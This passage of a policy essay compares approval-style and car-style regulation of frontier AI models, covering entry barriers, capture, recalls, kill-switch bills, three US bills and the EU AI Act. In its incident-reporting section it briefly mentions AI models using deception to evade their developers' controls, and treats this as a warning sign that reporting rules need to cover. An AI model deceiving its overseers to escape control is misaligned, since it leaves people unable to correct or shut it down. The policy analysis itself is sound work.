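Computing thresholds and separate approvals for particular uses are workable ways to define which general-purpose AI systems need a license, provided the regulator can revise the threshold. Critics say regulators can't license these systems without a clear definition, but the definition of a medical device is also disputed in some cases, and the FDA still regulates devices.

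#### Entry barriers

Large companies can pay for approval more easily than small ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that this could entrench the existing leaders, and suggests lighter rules and practical help for companies with few users.

Congress has tried something similar. In the July FRONTIER Act, duties such as an annual independent audit applied only to developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The office of the bill's sponsor, Congressman Jay Obernolte, argued that this would let smaller companies spend their time on new technology instead of red tape. If compliance cost $20 million, it would add at most 2 percent to the development spending of a company at that threshold, but could bankrupt a start-up with $30 million in the bank. The exemption leaves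 a gap, because a small developer might modify a powerful model in a dangerous way.

#### Slow review

The first ICD was approved after a two-year wait, and many AI models are obsolete at two years old. Delay also harms people who would have benefited from the product. Carpenter and Ezell reply that most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision. Reviewers who follow a model through development could therefore decide soon after the tests end. A regulator could also authorise a range of updates in advance, as the FDA does with change control plans.

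Either approach needs a lot of skilled staff. The Ada Lovelace Institute points to Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which has more than 1,000 people, and Carpenter and Ezell point to the more than 60,000 bank examiners that US government agencies employ. A regulator with a veto but too few reviewers would either have long queues or approve systems carelessly.

#### Capture

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. AI regulators would be vulnerable because AI companies employ most of the experts and know the most about their own models. The companies also try to influence the law. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft AI bill that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER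 Act and might make it even harder to legally stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposed remedies are compulsory industry fees, independent evaluators and a formal role for the public. Fees can also make an agency dependent on industry if its budget grows with the number of applications. But lighter regulation doesn't avoid capture. NHTSA had no power to approve cars, yet it relied on what its head of defects called an "honor system" for the companies' data.

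#### Harms that no trial can sample

An approval might reassure people about dangers that nobody had tested for. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes developing exploratory tests and monitoring models more closely after release. But the FDA's record shows that work planned for after approval may not get done. Five years after the agency approved new drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

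Carpenter and Ezell warn against the opposite mistake of refusing approval whenever someone can imagine a catastrophe. Such a rule would block every model. A regulator could instead approve a model for passing certain tests for known dangers, and state that this didn't make it safe in general. That would stop the models that can already be recognised as the worst. It wouldn't give the public the assurance that people usually want when they ask for an FDA for AI, and better funding or drafting can't provide that assurance until tests of general safety exist.

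### Regulating models more like cars

The alternative is to regulate AI the way NHTSA regulates cars. The government would publish performance standards for known dangers, companies would certify their own models, and an agency would check models in use, collect incident reports and press for recalls. Nobody would have to list every possible harm before the first sale, because a general duty to fix safety defects would cover the unexpected ones.

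AI models might be easier to check than cars. NHTSA has to buy a vehicle and crash it, while an AI regulator could test a model through an ordinary customer's account, which would make it harder for the company to supply a specially prepared version.

Writing the standard would be harder. A carmaker can practise the government's exact crash test, and improving a car to pass it makes the car protect people better in that crash. If an AI company has the questions, it can train the model on the answers without making it any safer. The agency would have to keep the questions secret, but then a company couldn't be sure that its model complied when it signed the certificate. The judges who rejected the air bag rule in 1972 objected to much the same uncertainty, which came from a badly specified crash-test dummy.

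Incident reporting needs a definition of an incident. This is fairly simple for cars, because a crash is easy to recognize. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares a June 2026 federal draft with two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The federal draft did not require actual harm, so it would have covered some near misses. But unlike the state laws, it left out cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls. That was a poor choice, since such deception may be the only warning before something worse.

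Companies would also have to report how much people used each model, because a count of incidents alone, like NHTSA's count of driverless-car crashes, can't show which model is more dangerous.

### What a recall could reach

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls or rents, and customers use it over the internet. The developer can withdraw it from every customer or restore an earlier version within minutes, whereas about a quarter of recalled vehicles are never repaired. In July 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)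 reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

Switching a model off ends the immediate danger but doesn't repair the fault. Waymo's trouble with school buses suggests how hard it can be to show that a new version fixes the fault. A sudden shutdown may also hurt people who depend on the model, such as patients of a clinic that uses it to sort urgent calls. Throttling the model or blocking one function will often do less harm. None of these measures would affect a stolen copy.

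Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone who downloads them can run a private copy. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants developers, deployers and hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to be required to restrict or retire a harmful model. That would stop new downloads from those sites, and cloud companies could refuse to run the model, but existing copies would keep working. A carmaker issuing a recall can look up the registered owners, but a developer may not know who holds its weights, and the people most likely to misuse them are unlikely to delete them or install a safer version.

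The case for testing before release is therefore stronger for published weights than for hosted models. A regulator could reasonably accept more uncertainty about a hosted model, because the company can withdraw it, as long as someone is monitoring it for problems. For published weights, the tests should include versions that testers have fine-tuned to remove the safeguards, because some users will do the same.

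There are two arguments against requiring approval before developers publish a model's weights. Independent researchers can study published weights without the developer's permission, and an American requirement wouldn't stop foreign developers from publishing similar models. The second argument depends on how good the foreign models are, because if they lag by a year, the requirement could still provide a year to prepare.

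### Three American bills

Congress had earlier considered the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which would have kept advanced AI systems out of interstate commerce until they met safety criteria in a programme run by the Department of Energy (Nextgov, 2025, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*). In June 2026 President Trump instead issued an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new models, according to Mollenkamp, a reporter for CQ Roll Call. A Senate draft bill that September would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

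By early December there were three main proposals, none of them law. Two House Democrats and a Republican released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had revised the FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte, a Republican, was no longer formally on the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

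| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | Company needs approval | Model must meet government standards |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

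The MONITOR Act comes closest to Carpenter and Ezell's definition, because a company would have to wait for approval before releasing a model. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The difference would matter most if the regulator were short of staff. An overloaded agency would delay releases if its approval were required, but it might miss a dangerous model if companies could release models unless it intervened.

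The choice of tester involves a similar trade-off. Private organisations can probably hire faster and pay better than the government, but a company that chooses and pays its own verifier has a reason to prefer a lenient one. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would work inside the company and test a model before even the company's own staff use it. This would address the danger of unreleased models, which a check at the point of sale would miss.

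The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Premarket approval of a medical device, by contrast, protects the manufacturer from many lawsuits. Combining review with liability seems wise while the tests are so weak, because developers would still have a financial reason to look for dangers the regulator hadn't thought of.

The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep meaningful human oversight of development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. This power has no real parallel in device or vehicle law. The FDA decides whether an improved defibrillator may go on sale, but not how quickly engineers may improve it.

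The SAFE AI Act's emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. AED makers had about as long to apply for approval after the 2015 order, but their devices changed slowly. AI developers could release one or more new generations of models between the one that prompted the rules and the date the rules took effect. A new agency needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, so starting only registration and incident reporting earlier would be more realistic than starting everything earlier.

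### The European Union's mixture

The EU's AI Act treats particular uses of AI separately from general-purpose models. A company that sells a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. Carpenter and Ezell mention this assessment as a control on market entry that differs from approval regulation. In most cases the company checks its own system against the law's requirements and signs a declaration, much as an American carmaker does. An outside body takes part in the assessment of some products that already require outside review, including many medical devices.

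General-purpose models don't need approval either. Their developers must document them, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

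The Act's duties for the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring, were due to begin on the same day, and its duties for AI built into products covered by other safety laws were due a year later. The EU has postponed the first set to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission can restrict a general-purpose model across the EU, but a company that builds a hiring system on that model doesn't have to assess that system under the Act until December 2027.
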